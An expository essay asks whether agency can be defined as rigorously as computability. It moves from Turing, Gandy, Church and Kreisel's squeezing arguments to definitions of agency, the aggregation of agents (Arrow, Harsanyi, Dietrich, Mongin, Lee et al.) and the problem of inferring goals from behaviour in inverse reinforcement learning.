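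Gandy wanted a similar result for machines. Turing's clerk changes one symbol at a time, but a machine can change many parts of its state at once. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, every cell in a grid switches on, switches off or stays the same at the same moment, according to the state of its neighbors, so a single step can change any number of cells. In 1980 Gandy formulated four principles for "discrete deterministic mechanical devices", which can work in parallel. Roughly, the first three are that each state of the device can be described as a structure built from basic parts, that there is a limit on how deeply those parts are nested, and that the structure can be assembled from pieces of bounded size. The fourth, *local causation*, is that each piece of the next state depends only on a bounded piece of the present one. Gandy proved that devices satisfying these principles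 compute nothing that Turing machines can't.

*An abstract model for parallel computations* explains that Turing based his restrictions on the limits of human memory, while Gandy based his on physics. If basic parts have a minimum size and no signal travels faster than light, only a limited number of parts can affect a given part within one step. Gandy acknowledged that this local causation would fail in a Newtonian world, where rigid rods could be any length and messengers could travel at any speed.

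Shagrir doubts that Gandy covered every kind of finite machine. One of his examples is a neural network that places n queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. It has n² nodes, and each node's next value depends on all the others, so the number of nodes affecting each one grows with the board and has no fixed limit. Shagrir and Itamar Pitowsky also describe a device, compatible with general relativity, that completes infinitely many steps in finite time and computes a function no Turing machine can. Gandy's theorem therefore also needs the assumption that a calculation finishes in finitely many steps.

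Even with these exceptions, both arguments lead to boundedness and locality, although one starts from a clerk's memory and the other from the speed of light.

### How Gödel changed his mind

When Gödel rejected Church's proposal in 1934, he suggested writing down axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and seeing what followed. He later said that at the time he was also not at all convinced that his own definition, the general recursive functions, covered every possible kind of recursion.

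The proof that Gödel's functions were the λ-definable ones didn't persuade him. By Kleene's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Gödel seems to have accepted Church's thesis only after Turing's formulation appeared. He then called Turing's analysis "correct … beyond any doubt" and said that logicians had not perceived the concept of a mechanical procedure sharply before. Church wrote in 1937 that Turing's definition had the advantage of making the identification with effectiveness immediately evident.

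Gödel was only one person, but Church's case did have a specific weakness. One of Church's arguments was that a function is effectively calculable if a system of logic can prove each of its values, one step at a time. To conclude that all such functions are recursive, Church had to assume that each step is recursive. He gave examples of logics where this is true, but no general reason for it. Sieg called this the "stumbling block". According to Shagrir, all the precise characterizations of computability rest on the same unanalyzed assumption, that the most basic steps are Turing computable. Kreisel's worry about a systematic error therefore applied to this assumption, and further equivalence proofs couldn't settle it. Turing's argument could, because it starts with what a person can take in and shows that each step must be simple enough for a machine.

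### How much agreement is worth

Several definitions can agree and still all be too narrow. Programs that fix each loop's number of repetitions before the loop starts compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. Here too, a definition based on programs matches one based on equations, but both exclude Ackermann's function, which a person can calculate by rote.

Still, Church had a reason to say that the equivalence of two such different and natural definitions strengthened his case. Suppose each of two definitions has a 0.7 chance of being right. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. Suppose also that two wrong definitions would coincide only once in a hundred cases. If we then learn that the definitions agree, the probability that they are right rises to

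0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09 × 0.01) ≈ 0.998.

But if any error in one definition were also in the other, the two would agree whether they were right or wrong, so their agreement would leave the probability at 0.7. The definitions of the 1930s fell between these two cases, because they differed greatly in form but shared an assumption about elementary steps.

Because the definitions are provably equivalent, an argument for one also supports the others. If Turing's argument shows that his machines capture effective calculability, then λ-definability and general recursiveness capture it too.

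Shagrir notes that computer science textbooks mostly defend the Church–Turing thesis on the grounds that many definitions of computability agree and nobody has found a counterexample. His explanation is that computer scientists now apply the thesis to finite machines in general, and many of them think nobody has analyzed, or perhaps could analyze, what a finite machine is. Without such an analysis, the agreement among definitions is the best evidence they have.

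### Squeezing an informal notion

Kreisel found another way to connect an informal notion with a formal one. According to *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021), the standard reference is a paper he published in 1967, and his subject there was logical validity rather than computability. His *squeezing argument* needs two precisely defined conditions. One, S, is clearly sufficient for the informal notion I, and the other, N, is clearly necessary. The extension of I therefore lies between those of S and N:

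S ⊆ I ⊆ N.

This alone shows very little. Smith (2010) remarks in *Squeezing arguments* that the extension of "tall", as applied to men, lies between those of "over seven foot" and "over five foot". But if we can also prove that everything satisfying N satisfies S, then I, S and N all have the same extension, even though nobody has given an exact definition of I.

In Kreisel's case, I is the notion of an argument that is valid because of its form. S is having a proof in a standard system of first-order logic, and it guarantees I because each rule of such a system clearly preserves validity. N is having no counterexample among the whole numbers. For example, the argument "every mouse is a mammal, Pip is a mammal, so Pip is a mouse" has a counterexample. If "mouse" means a multiple of 4, "mammal" means an even number and "Pip" means the number 6, the premises are true and the conclusion is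 false, so its form doesn't make it valid. It follows from the proof of the completeness theorem that every first-order argument without a counterexample of this kind has a proof, so S, I and N apply to the same first-order arguments.

Smith stresses that the informal notion needs sharpening before a squeeze can work. People disagree, for example, about whether a valid argument's premises must be relevant to its conclusion, and no theorem can settle that. "Can be computed" is similarly unsettled until we say whether people or machines do the computing and whether time matters. Smith thinks a squeeze is possible once we sharpen the phrase to mean calculation by a step-by-step routine. Recursiveness can serve as S, and the hard part is finding N. Turing's limits are too strict to serve as N because of the fixed tape, so Smith proposes to relax them.

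In a 2016 mailing-list post, *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, the mathematician Timothy Chow points out that only part of a squeezing argument is mathematics. Someone still has to accept that S is sufficient and N is necessary. In that respect, a squeezing argument is like Turing's analysis. *Human-Effective Computability* reports that Kreisel himself regarded Turing's analysis as a particularly successful case of informal rigor.

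### A squeeze for agency

To try this on agency, we need a fairly definite informal notion and one kind of object to apply it to. We will take an agent to be a system that acts as it does because of what its actions bring about, and we will consider only machines whose inner workings we know, in surroundings that an experimenter can alter. Three of the definitions from the previous section then apply directly, and we can combine them into a demanding sufficient condition.

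One candidate for S combines three conditions. The system would change its policy if its actions had different effects, as Kenton and colleagues require. Its internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs on which it acts optimally, as Biehl and Virgo require. It also has a positive MEG score for the goal in that interpretation.

**Candidate for N.** At least one of the system's possible outputs would make a difference to what happens around it.

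N is hard to dispute if we judge a system by what it does. It excludes the rock in the pipe, which has only one output, and the thermostat with its heater unplugged. But it includes a lamp that switches on and off at random, which fails S because it would keep switching in the same way whatever effect that had. The lamp therefore shows that N does not imply S.

We could try a stricter N, such as a positive MEG score for some goal. That excludes the random lamp, but it also excludes a person who plays rock-paper-scissors against a very clever opponent by choosing each option with probability 1/3, which is the safest strategy. This player has the same policy as a fair die and scores 0 for every utility function, yet many people would say the player is acting for a good reason.

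Adding adaptation to N would exclude AlphaGo's policy network, which keeps playing for more territory when the rules change. Kenton and colleagues would accept this exclusion, but Orseau and colleagues presumably would not, because they consider the network a strong candidate for the intentional stance. Adaptation therefore isn't clearly necessary.

S has a problem too, because a thermostat can meet it. Suppose a thermostat lacks information about how its heater is wired. The first time the room is cold, it sets the switch to one position and measures whether the room gets warmer or colder. If the wiring is reversed, it reverses its own rule, and if nothing happens, it leaves the switch alone. This thermostat adapts, we can read its states as beliefs about the wiring and the temperature, and it scores well for keeping the room at 20 degrees. People who hesitate to call an ordinary thermostat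 an agent will probably hesitate over this one too. We could add planning or self-maintenance to S until nobody hesitated, but that would only widen the gap.

The systems left in the gap include the ordinary thermostat, the clockwork mouse and AlphaGo's network, which are the same systems that the definitions classify differently. We can't write a condition strict enough to place them on one side without first deciding which definitions classify them correctly.

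Smith might reply that the notion needs more sharpening. If we stipulate that agents adapt to changes in the effects of their actions, a squeezing argument looks more promising. *Discovering Agents* proves that its procedure finds the right decisions under five assumptions, which would be a start. Logicians made a similar choice when they settled on calculation by rote, but they could work out which notion they needed from the problem they were trying to solve. As Shagrir observes, a supermachine's answer to the *Entscheidungsproblem* would have been irrelevant if no human could follow the method. People who study agency have different problems, which can call for different notions. For example, there is good reason to treat AlphaGo's network as an agent when predicting its next move, but good reason not to when predicting what it would do under new rules.

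### Looking for an elementary step

Turing's argument worked because he could break any calculation into small steps that we can recognize without knowing what the calculation is for or how it will end. There are finitely many kinds of step, and a clerk who carries out any sequence of them according to a fixed table is following a routine. This raises the question of whether agency can be broken down in a similar way.

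A single choice is the obvious candidate for a basic step of agency, but recognizing one requires knowing what else could have been done and what would have followed. When the mouse turns left, the turn alone doesn't show whether it was aiming at anything, since a coin toss could have produced the same movement. In Go, a player may give up several stones to gain more territory fifty moves later, and we can't tell that sacrifice from a blunder by looking at the move alone. MEG does add up a score for each decision, but each score depends on all the later consequences.

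A feedback loop is easier to recognize. The system measures something, compares it with a set value and acts to reduce the difference. We can find the parts that do this without knowing anything about the rest of the system. But if having such a loop were enough, the float valve in a toilet tank and every ordinary thermostat would qualify. Some purposeful actions also involve no loop. A person who throws a dart may be aiming at the bullseye even though they can't correct the dart's flight.

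A belief update comes closest to a step of agency that we can check on its own. In Biehl and Virgo's definition, once we have a map from internal states to beliefs and a model of the world, we can check each transition by applying Bayes' rule. But the map and the model apply to the whole machine, so we have to choose them before checking any step. They play much the same role as the notation in Rescorla's objection, except that we have no agreed way to exclude contrived maps and models. A system can also update its beliefs perfectly and do nothing with them. A barometer that stored its readings could track the chance of rain without being an agent. To be an agent, a system must take the best action given its beliefs, and which action is best depends on everything that might follow.

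The candidates that we can recognize locally are too broad, and narrowing them requires referring to the system's future or its goal. These three failures don't prove that agency has no elementary step, but they suggest that such a step would have to be quite unlike Turing's steps, which can be understood without reference to a goal.

Dresner argues in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* that computation in Turing's sense is something a person does intentionally, by moving symbols around where others can see them. If so, Turing's analysis included an agent from the beginning. Turing didn't have to explain what made the clerk an agent, because each step was so simple that the clerk's purposes made no difference to it. An analysis of agency can't have this advantage, because it would be circular if its elementary steps needed an agent to carry them out.

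### Grounding or convergence

A proof that MEG, calculated under interventions, picks out the same systems as the definition in *Discovering Agents* would be valuable, but it wouldn't tell us whether the two definitions shared an error. A shared error would be more likely than it was for the definitions of computability in 1936, because both definitions of agency draw on Dennett's account and the same researchers worked on both.

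If someone found an argument as convincing as Turing's for just one definition of agency, its disagreement with the other definitions would matter little, because we would know which ones to correct. The lack of such an argument is therefore a more serious problem than the disagreement among the definitions.

The disagreement over definitions of agency still matters because it affects whether an argument like Turing's is possible for agency. Turing could justify his definition of computability because logicians already agreed well enough on which activity they wanted to capture. If the definitions of agency differ because they are meant to capture different things, each may need its own supporting analysis, and even if every analysis succeeded, the definitions would still conflict over whether a thermostat is an agent.

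## Composition: combining computable functions and combining agents

Turing broke calculation into simple steps. To get from these steps to a whole class of functions, we also have to be able to join calculations together without leaving the class. If f and g are computable, so is g(f(x)), which applies f and then applies g to the result. Mathematicians call this property *closure under composition*. For example, a clerk who can double a number by rote and add 7 by rote can also double a number and then add 7, by following the first list of instructions, copying out the answer and using it to start the second list.

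Many classes of functions are not closed under composition. For example, adding 10 belongs to the class of functions that never raise their input by more than 10, but adding 10 twice raises the input by 20.

### Building the computable functions

Kleene showed how to build every general recursive function from a few pieces. The base functions are the function that always gives 0, the function that adds one, and the *projections*, each of which picks out one of several inputs. Three operations make new functions from old ones:

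- *Composition* feeds the outputs of some functions into another.
- *Primitive recursion* starts from f(0) and calculates each f(x + 1) from x and f(x).
- *Minimization* tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number passes a given test. For the whole-number part of √10, the test is whether (z + 1)² is greater than 10, and the first z to pass is 3.

We can prove that every general recursive function is λ-definable without checking the infinitely many functions one by one. We only need to show that the base functions are λ-definable, and that each operation for building new functions gives a λ-definable function when applied to λ-definable functions. This covers the whole class because every function in it is built from the base functions in finitely many operations.

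### Translating addition

The recursion equations for addition amount to starting with x and applying S, the function that adds one, y times. In the λ-calculus, the numeral for y already means "do something y times", so the translation is short:

S = λn.λf.λx.f (n f x)
add = λm.λn.n S m

For 2 + 1, this gives 1 S 2, which reduces to S 2 and then to λf.λx.f(f(f x)), the numeral 3. For other recursions, the expression must also record the current stage. Composition is λx.g (f x), and minimization uses an expression that can restart itself.

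A Turing machine can carry out any λ-calculation because each step only requires searching for symbols and copying them. The machine finds an expression of the form (λx.M) N, renames variables if necessary, and puts a copy of N wherever x stands for the input in M.

To get from machines back to recursion equations, we can turn the tape into numbers, with 1 for a stroke and 0 for a blank. Let L be the binary number to the left of the scanned square. Let R be the binary number that starts at the scanned square and continues to the right, written backwards so that the scanned square is its last digit. For 2 + 1, the tape is 1101 and the machine is on the first square, so L is 0 and R is 1011 in binary, which is 11 in decimal.

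The addition routine needs three states. The machine stays in A until it fills the gap, stays in B until it reaches the blank after the second block, and erases the last stroke in C. Whenever it leaves a stroke behind and moves right, L becomes 2L + 1, and R becomes half of R, rounded down.

| Step | State | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 11 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | B | 7 | 1 |
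| 4 | B | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | C | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | Stop | 7 | 0 |

The final L is 7, or 111 in binary, which represents three strokes. Doubling, halving and checking for oddness are easy to build from the base functions, so a single step of the machine is a recursive function of the state, L and R. Primitive recursion repeats that step t times, minimization finds the first t at which the machine has stopped (here 6), and composition extracts the answer. The same method works for any Turing machine.

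These translations form a circle, so the three classes are the same. Closure under composition lets us translate a whole calculation one step at a time, but it doesn't single out the computable functions, because the primitive recursive functions have it too.

### When a group has no goal

Policies are also easy to combine, because wiring two deterministic machines together produces another deterministic machine. The combined machine has a goal by Biehl and Virgo's definition, since an observer can always reward a machine for doing exactly what it does.

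It would be more interesting if the combined system's goal came from the goals of its parts, but even a system that hardly anyone would call an agent can meet that condition. For example, two mice in separate mazes might each always go toward their own cheese. If the utility function counts the pieces of cheese they get, the MEG formula gives the pair a score of log 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible for two choices with two options each.

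In other cases, combining agents leaves no goal at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) begins with three people who rank three options:

1. A over B over C
2. B over C over A
3. C over A over B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A utility function for the majority's preferences would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. A trader can also easily exploit the group. Suppose the group owns C, and the trader offers to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, charging one euro each time. If the members care enough about the options, a majority will approve every swap, and the group will own C again but have three euros less.

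The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He required a procedure to turn any combination of individual rankings into a group ranking, possibly with ties. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. Nobody may be a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always adopts. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. With at least two people and three options, no procedure meets all these conditions, although particular groups can still have a ranking, for example when everyone agrees.

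Combining beliefs causes a similar problem. Suppose a committee should close a swimming pool if the water is dirty and the filter is beyond repair. One member believes both, another believes only that the water is dirty, and the third believes only that the filter is beyond repair. A majority accepts each condition, but only one member accepts both, so a majority opposes closing the pool. List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure that treats the members equally and decides every proposition by the same rule will always give consistent results.

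List and Pettit nevertheless think that some groups are agents. *Collective Wisdom* explains that their account requires an organizational structure for forming collective judgments, such as a voting procedure, which a court has and a random crowd of pedestrians does not. The pool committee could vote on the two reasons and accept whatever follows. It would then be consistent, but it would close the pool against the wishes of two of its three members. Either of those two could prevent this by voting dishonestly about the water or the filter, but then the committee's official beliefs would partly reflect its members' tactics.

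### Adding utilities

The result is more encouraging for groups that agree on the probabilities. Suppose the members and the group all maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. The economist John Harsanyi proved this in 1955, and *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) derives it as a special case of a broader theorem.

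If each of the three voters has a utility of 2 for their first choice, 1 for their second and 0 for their third, then equal weights give every option a total of 3, so the cycle becomes a tie. If voter 1 counts double, the totals are 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. Adding utilities avoids Arrow's result by using the strength of people's preferences, which Arrow left out because he thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense.

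Arrow's doubt matters here because multiplying all of one voter's utilities by 2 changes the group's total but none of that voter's choices. The voters' behavior therefore can't determine the weights. Combining two agents in Harsanyi's way requires us to decide how much each one counts, whereas the result of composing two functions depends only on the functions and their order.

A weighted sum also can't represent some ideas of fairness. If two mice want a piece of cheese that can't be divided, the group's expected utility from tossing a coin for it is the average of its utilities from giving it to each mouse, so the coin toss can never be better than both of those outcomes. A group that strictly prefers the coin toss because it is fair isn't maximizing expected utility over who gets the cheese.

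### Members who disagree about the facts

Dietrich adapts an example from earlier work in which two gentlemen decide whether to duel. Each thinks he has a 0.85 chance of winning. Gentleman 1 has a utility of 1 for winning and −5 for losing, while the reckless gentleman 2 has 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. The duel has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 for gentleman 1 and 0.85 for gentleman 2, so both want to fight.

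But if the group averages its members' utilities and probabilities, it assigns a utility of 0.5 to gentleman 1 winning and −2 to gentleman 2 winning, and gives each result a probability of 0.5. The duel's expected utility is then −0.75, so the group refuses a duel that both its members want.

The problem isn't specific to averaging. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin considers two people who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. He proves that if their group maximizes expected utility and adopts every strict preference they share, one member must dictate both the group's probabilities and its utilities. If the group must also side with one member whenever the other is indifferent, no group preference can meet all the conditions.

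The reason is fairly simple. To respect unanimity, the group's expected utility has to be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. For each state s and outcome x, and ignoring constants, this requires

p₀(s) u₀(x) = a₁ p₁(s) u₁(x) + a₂ p₂(s) u₂(x),

where p₀ and u₀ belong to the group, and a₁ and a₂ are the weights. With equal weights, the group's utilities in the state where gentleman 1 would win are proportional to 0.85u₁ + 0.15u₂. In the state where gentleman 2 would win, they are proportional to 0.15u₁ + 0.85u₂. The group's values change with the facts about who is stronger, so it doesn't have a single utility function. It gets one only if one gentleman's weight is zero.

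Mongin considers allowing utilities to depend on the state. The paradox then disappears, because any sum with positive weights will do, but we can no longer infer the group's beliefs from its choices. If we double a state's probability and halve all the utilities in that state, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, every choice stays the same. Mongin writes that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox." The group therefore counts as an agent only under a weaker definition of agency.

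We could instead require a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only in some cases. The gentlemen agree to fight only because they disagree about who would win. Mongin (2017, written in 1997) calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that a group has no duty to respect it. This seems right for the duel, since at least one of the gentlemen is badly mistaken about his chances.

Dietrich takes up this idea and adds that a rational group should update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose there are three states: gentleman 1 is stronger, gentleman 2 is stronger, or gentleman 2 has a better weapon. Gentleman 1's probabilities are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and gentleman 2's are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both then learn that gentleman 2 does not have a better weapon. If the group averages their original probabilities and then updates, its probability that gentleman 1 is stronger rises from 0.50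 to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and it decides to fight. If each member updates first, to 0.94 and 0.50, the group's average is 0.72 and it refuses to fight.

A geometric average avoids this conflict. For each state, the group multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The answer is now 0.80 whether the group updates before or after combining. Dietrich proves that a group must combine utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by a weighted geometric average if it meets three conditions: it updates by Bayes' rule, respects unanimous indifference when its members share all their beliefs, and doesn't change its preferences abruptly when theirs change slightly. The result holds except when there are exactly two states.

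So expected-utility maximizers can form a larger expected-utility maximizer, even if they agree only that some state is possible. But the group's probabilities depend on how we divide up the states. Suppose two people each give rain a probability of 0.5, so their geometric average is also 0.5. If we split "no rain" into sun and cloud, and one person gives these 0.49 and 0.01 while the other gives them 0.01 and 0.49, the group's probability of rain rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.07 + 0.07) = 0.78. An ordinary average would stay at 0.5.

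### Agents made of parts

We can break a complicated computable function down into simpler ones and finally into base functions, all of which are computable. A mouse, by contrast, is an agent made of cells and molecules, and the molecules are not agents. Dennett suggested breaking a mind down into simpler and simpler agents, until the simplest have jobs that a machine could do. This fits his view that agency is a matter of degree, but a yes-or-no definition has to specify at what point in the breakdown the parts are no longer agents.

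A definition of agency also has to specify which arrangements of non-agents make an agent. The cells of a mouse would not make a mouse if they were arranged differently. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, but a thermostat together with its design process is. Rules for combining agents don't help with this, because they don't explain how the first agents arise from non-agents.

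In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan interviews Kulveit, who wants a theory that covers both levels. Kulveit leads a research group in Prague that studies systems made up of humans and AIs. He points out that game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two companies, but is much less useful for a company and its employees. Social choice theory, the field Arrow shaped, goes from the members to the group, but it typically produces a contract or a decision instead of another agent. Markets and their traders influence each other, but Kulveit thinks markets allow too few kinds of interaction.

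One of his test cases is a cult whose members lose some of their own agency to the group but approve of what they are doing. Harsanyi's theorem can't be used to identify the problem, because if the cult has made all its members want what it wants, any positive weights give the same preferences and every unanimity condition holds.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit asks for a formalism that treats a whole and its parts as the same type of object and lets a company have the goal of making its employees more loyal. He doesn't claim to have one. A reviewer of the post offers a toy model in which a choice is intentional if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both toss. Player 1's toss is intentional because it would be the single best option if player 1 wanted to match player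 2 and believed that player 2 would toss if player 1 did, but would otherwise choose the opposite side. Player 2's toss is intentional for the same reason, with the roles reversed.

If we treat the two players as one decision-maker, its expected utility from tossing both coins is the average of its utilities for the four equally likely results. The pair could have chosen any of these results directly, and at least one has a utility no lower than the average. Tossing both coins is therefore never the single best option, so the pair has no collective intention even though both players have intentions of their own.

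### Pooling probabilistic agents

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) gives the most detailed theory of composite agents so far. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, each with a nonzero probability. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, so it prefers outcomes it considers more likely. A composite agent is the weighted geometric average of its members' distributions, the same rule that Dietrich derived for beliefs. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the composite distribution than under its own.

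With only two outcomes, two different agents can never form a composite that benefits one without harming the other. The composite's distribution is an average, so it lies between theirs. If both agents favor the same outcome, the one that favors it more strongly loses, and if they favor different outcomes, both lose. Arrow's impossibility theorem, by contrast, applies only when there are at least three options.

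With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose one agent's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the other's are 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. With equal weights, the composite gives about 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04. Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.38 to −0.36, because the composite moves probability from the outcomes they disagree about to the one they both favor. Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary weighted average can never help one member without harming another, however many outcomes there are. They also prove that in some groups, the members can't all benefit from a geometric average, whatever positive weights we choose.

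In their theory, any agent can also be split into any number of different agents whose geometric average is the original. Replacing a member of a group with such parts leaves the composite agent unchanged. But a member can benefit from joining a group while one of its own parts is made worse off.

These results depend on a very broad notion of agent. A loaded die qualifies because it has a probability distribution over six outcomes. A weather forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.9 would count as favoring rain. Splitting a distribution into parts is a purely mathematical operation, like writing 10 as 3 + 7 or 4 + 6. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the parts need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real neural network.

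### Restricting the operations

Someone who thinks agents do compose could reply that combining computable functions needs restrictions too. For each number n, either the function that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" gives the correct answer to whether the nth Turing machine ever halts. Both functions are computable. But if we combine infinitely many such functions, using the correct one for each n, we get a function that no Turing machine can compute. Composition preserves computability because it joins only finitely many functions at a time. Perhaps agents also compose under the right operations.

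Majority voting works, for example, if the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the farther it is from their favorite. Three people choosing an office temperature of 18, 20 or 22 degrees might well have such *single-peaked* preferences. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of these voters never produces a cycle. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the preferences in the voting cycle are not single-peaked however A, B and C are arranged, because each option is somebody's last choice and single-peaked preferences never put the middle option last.

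Restricting voters to single-peaked preferences gives a kind of closure. If majorities ranked the middle of three options below both of the others, at least one voter would belong to both majorities and would rank the middle option last, which single-peakedness rules out. The group's preferences are therefore also single-peaked, so the group can vote as a member of a larger group.

But the result depends on how we group the voters. Suppose nine people vote in three groups of three. Two groups prefer 20 degrees to 22 by two votes to one, and the third prefers 22 unanimously. The groups choose 20 by two to one, although five of the nine people prefer 22. Grouping doesn't matter when we compose functions, since h(g(f(x))) is the same function whether we first combine f with g or g with h. It also doesn't matter for the geometric averages of Lee and colleagues, as long as each group's weight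 is the total of its members' weights.

Suppose we wanted a proof like the one for addition, showing that the adaptation test in *Discovering Agents* and some cutoff on MEG pick out the same systems. We would first need some basic agents that both definitions accept, which excludes the ordinary thermostat. We would then need a short list of operations and a proof, under each definition, that these operations always turn agents into agents. The operations would have to be enough to build every agent, so at least one would have to make an agent out of parts that aren't agents. Finally, translating two agents and then combining them would have to give the same result as combining them and then translating.

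Dietrich's rule comes closest to a suitable operation, because it combines expected-utility maximizers into another expected-utility maximizer. But it requires that we already know each member's probabilities and utilities. With a mouse in a maze, we can observe only its behavior and anatomy, so we would have to work out what it believes and wants before we could combine it with anything.

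## Ends: whether goals can be read off behavior

Turing's theory doesn't require us to know a machine's goal, because the table of instructions determines which function the machine computes. A routine for addition turns a block of two strokes and a block of one into a block of three, whether someone is using it to total a bill or started it by accident. It can be very hard to find out which function a table computes, and no general method can decide whether an arbitrary table computes addition, but there is always an answer.

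Agency seems different from computability because a system succeeds or fails only relative to an end. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees does well if the aim is comfort and badly if the aim is to save fuel.

Many tables compute addition, so we can't work back from a function to a single table either. This isn't a problem in computability theory, because a function counts as computable if at least one table computes it. Most functions of whole numbers have no table, because we can list all the tables one after another but can't list all the functions that way. Perhaps we could define agents similarly, as systems whose behavior is the best way to pursue at least one goal, but this would be useful only if some systems failed the test.

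### Rewards that fit a walk

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of working out a reward function from behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the behavior is optimal and describes all the reward functions that would make it optimal.

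Suppose a mouse lives in a corridor of three squares. It always moves right, and stays put when it reaches the end. Let l, m and r be the rewards for being on the left, middle and right squares, and suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. The total value of starting on each square is then

V(right) = r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = 10r
V(middle) = m + 9r
V(left) = l + 0.9m + 8.1r.

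The mouse's policy is optimal if moving right always leads to a square at least as valuable as moving left would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives Ng and Russell's general condition from the same comparison. For this corridor, it comes down to

r ≥ m and 0.9r + 0.1m ≥ l.

Both inequalities hold if there is cheese on the right (l = 0, m = 0, r = 1), if there is a cat on the left (l = −1, m = 0, r = 0), or if the reward is 0 everywhere, because then it makes no difference what the mouse does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that the zero reward fits every policy and so is always a possible solution.

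Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and we maximize the sum of the margins by which moving right beats moving left on the three squares. The best choice is then 1 for the right square and −1 for the other two, which amounts to wanting cheese. This is a sensible guess, but it would be wrong if the mouse were running away from a cat.

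Cao, Cohen and Szpruch observe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior leaves the reward uncertain. They offer a solution for entropy-regularized problems, in which an agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random. Such an agent takes the better option more often, but not every time. If a mouse behaves this way and takes one path four times as often as another, we can calculate how much better the first path is for it. If it always took the first path, we would learn only that it preferred that path. But the calculation works only if we already know how the mouse turns its goals into choices.

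### Goals and planners

We usually don't know how a person turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore treats a person's behavior as the result of two unknowns, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

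Any reward function fits any policy given a suitable planner, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless. This would be a serious problem for a machine that tried to serve someone after watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards and *regret*, the value a policy loses compared with the best policy. Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that the person's behavior doesn't rule out.

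The usual way to choose among too many hypotheses is Occam's razor, which favors the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length and argue that it doesn't help. Take a chess player who loses most of her games. We would naturally say that she wants to win and plans badly. Suppose the shortest program for any pair that fits her policy is 1,000,000 bits long. With a few more bits, the program can apply the planner to the reward and output her policy. A few more turn the policy into any of these pairs:

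- a planner that makes her moves whatever the reward is, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for making exactly her moves and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for making exactly her moves and 0 for anything else.

If these conversions take 200 bits, each of the three pairs needs at most 1,000,200 bits. All three are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, whichever that is.

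A similar trick works on the natural reading. We can replace her reward function with its negative, so that she wants to lose, and have her planner reverse the sign of any reward before planning as it did originally. The two reversals cancel out, so she makes the same moves. The new description is only a few bits longer, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants to win or lose.

Like any description length, the 200-bit figure depends on the programming language. The argument assumes a language that can briefly express operations such as "apply the planner" and "reverse the sign", as ordinary languages can.

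Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the natural reading is not among the simplest, partly because human bias is complex. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of someone's policy only has to give the price they would pay, while the natural reading also has to specify how much of that price reflects a liking for chocolate and how much reflects bias. People from different cultures make such judgments differently, and the same person may change their mind.

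These reasons aren't conclusive. If a brain contains something like a goal and a planner, the shortest way to generate its behavior might use them, however complicated they are. The argument about silly pairs also has a counterpart in physics. We can describe the history of the world by giving a starting state and some laws, or by giving "laws" that simply list everything that happens. If the first description is the shortest, the second is only slightly longer, because it can use the first to produce the list. Few people would conclude from this that simplicity doesn't help us find the laws of physics.

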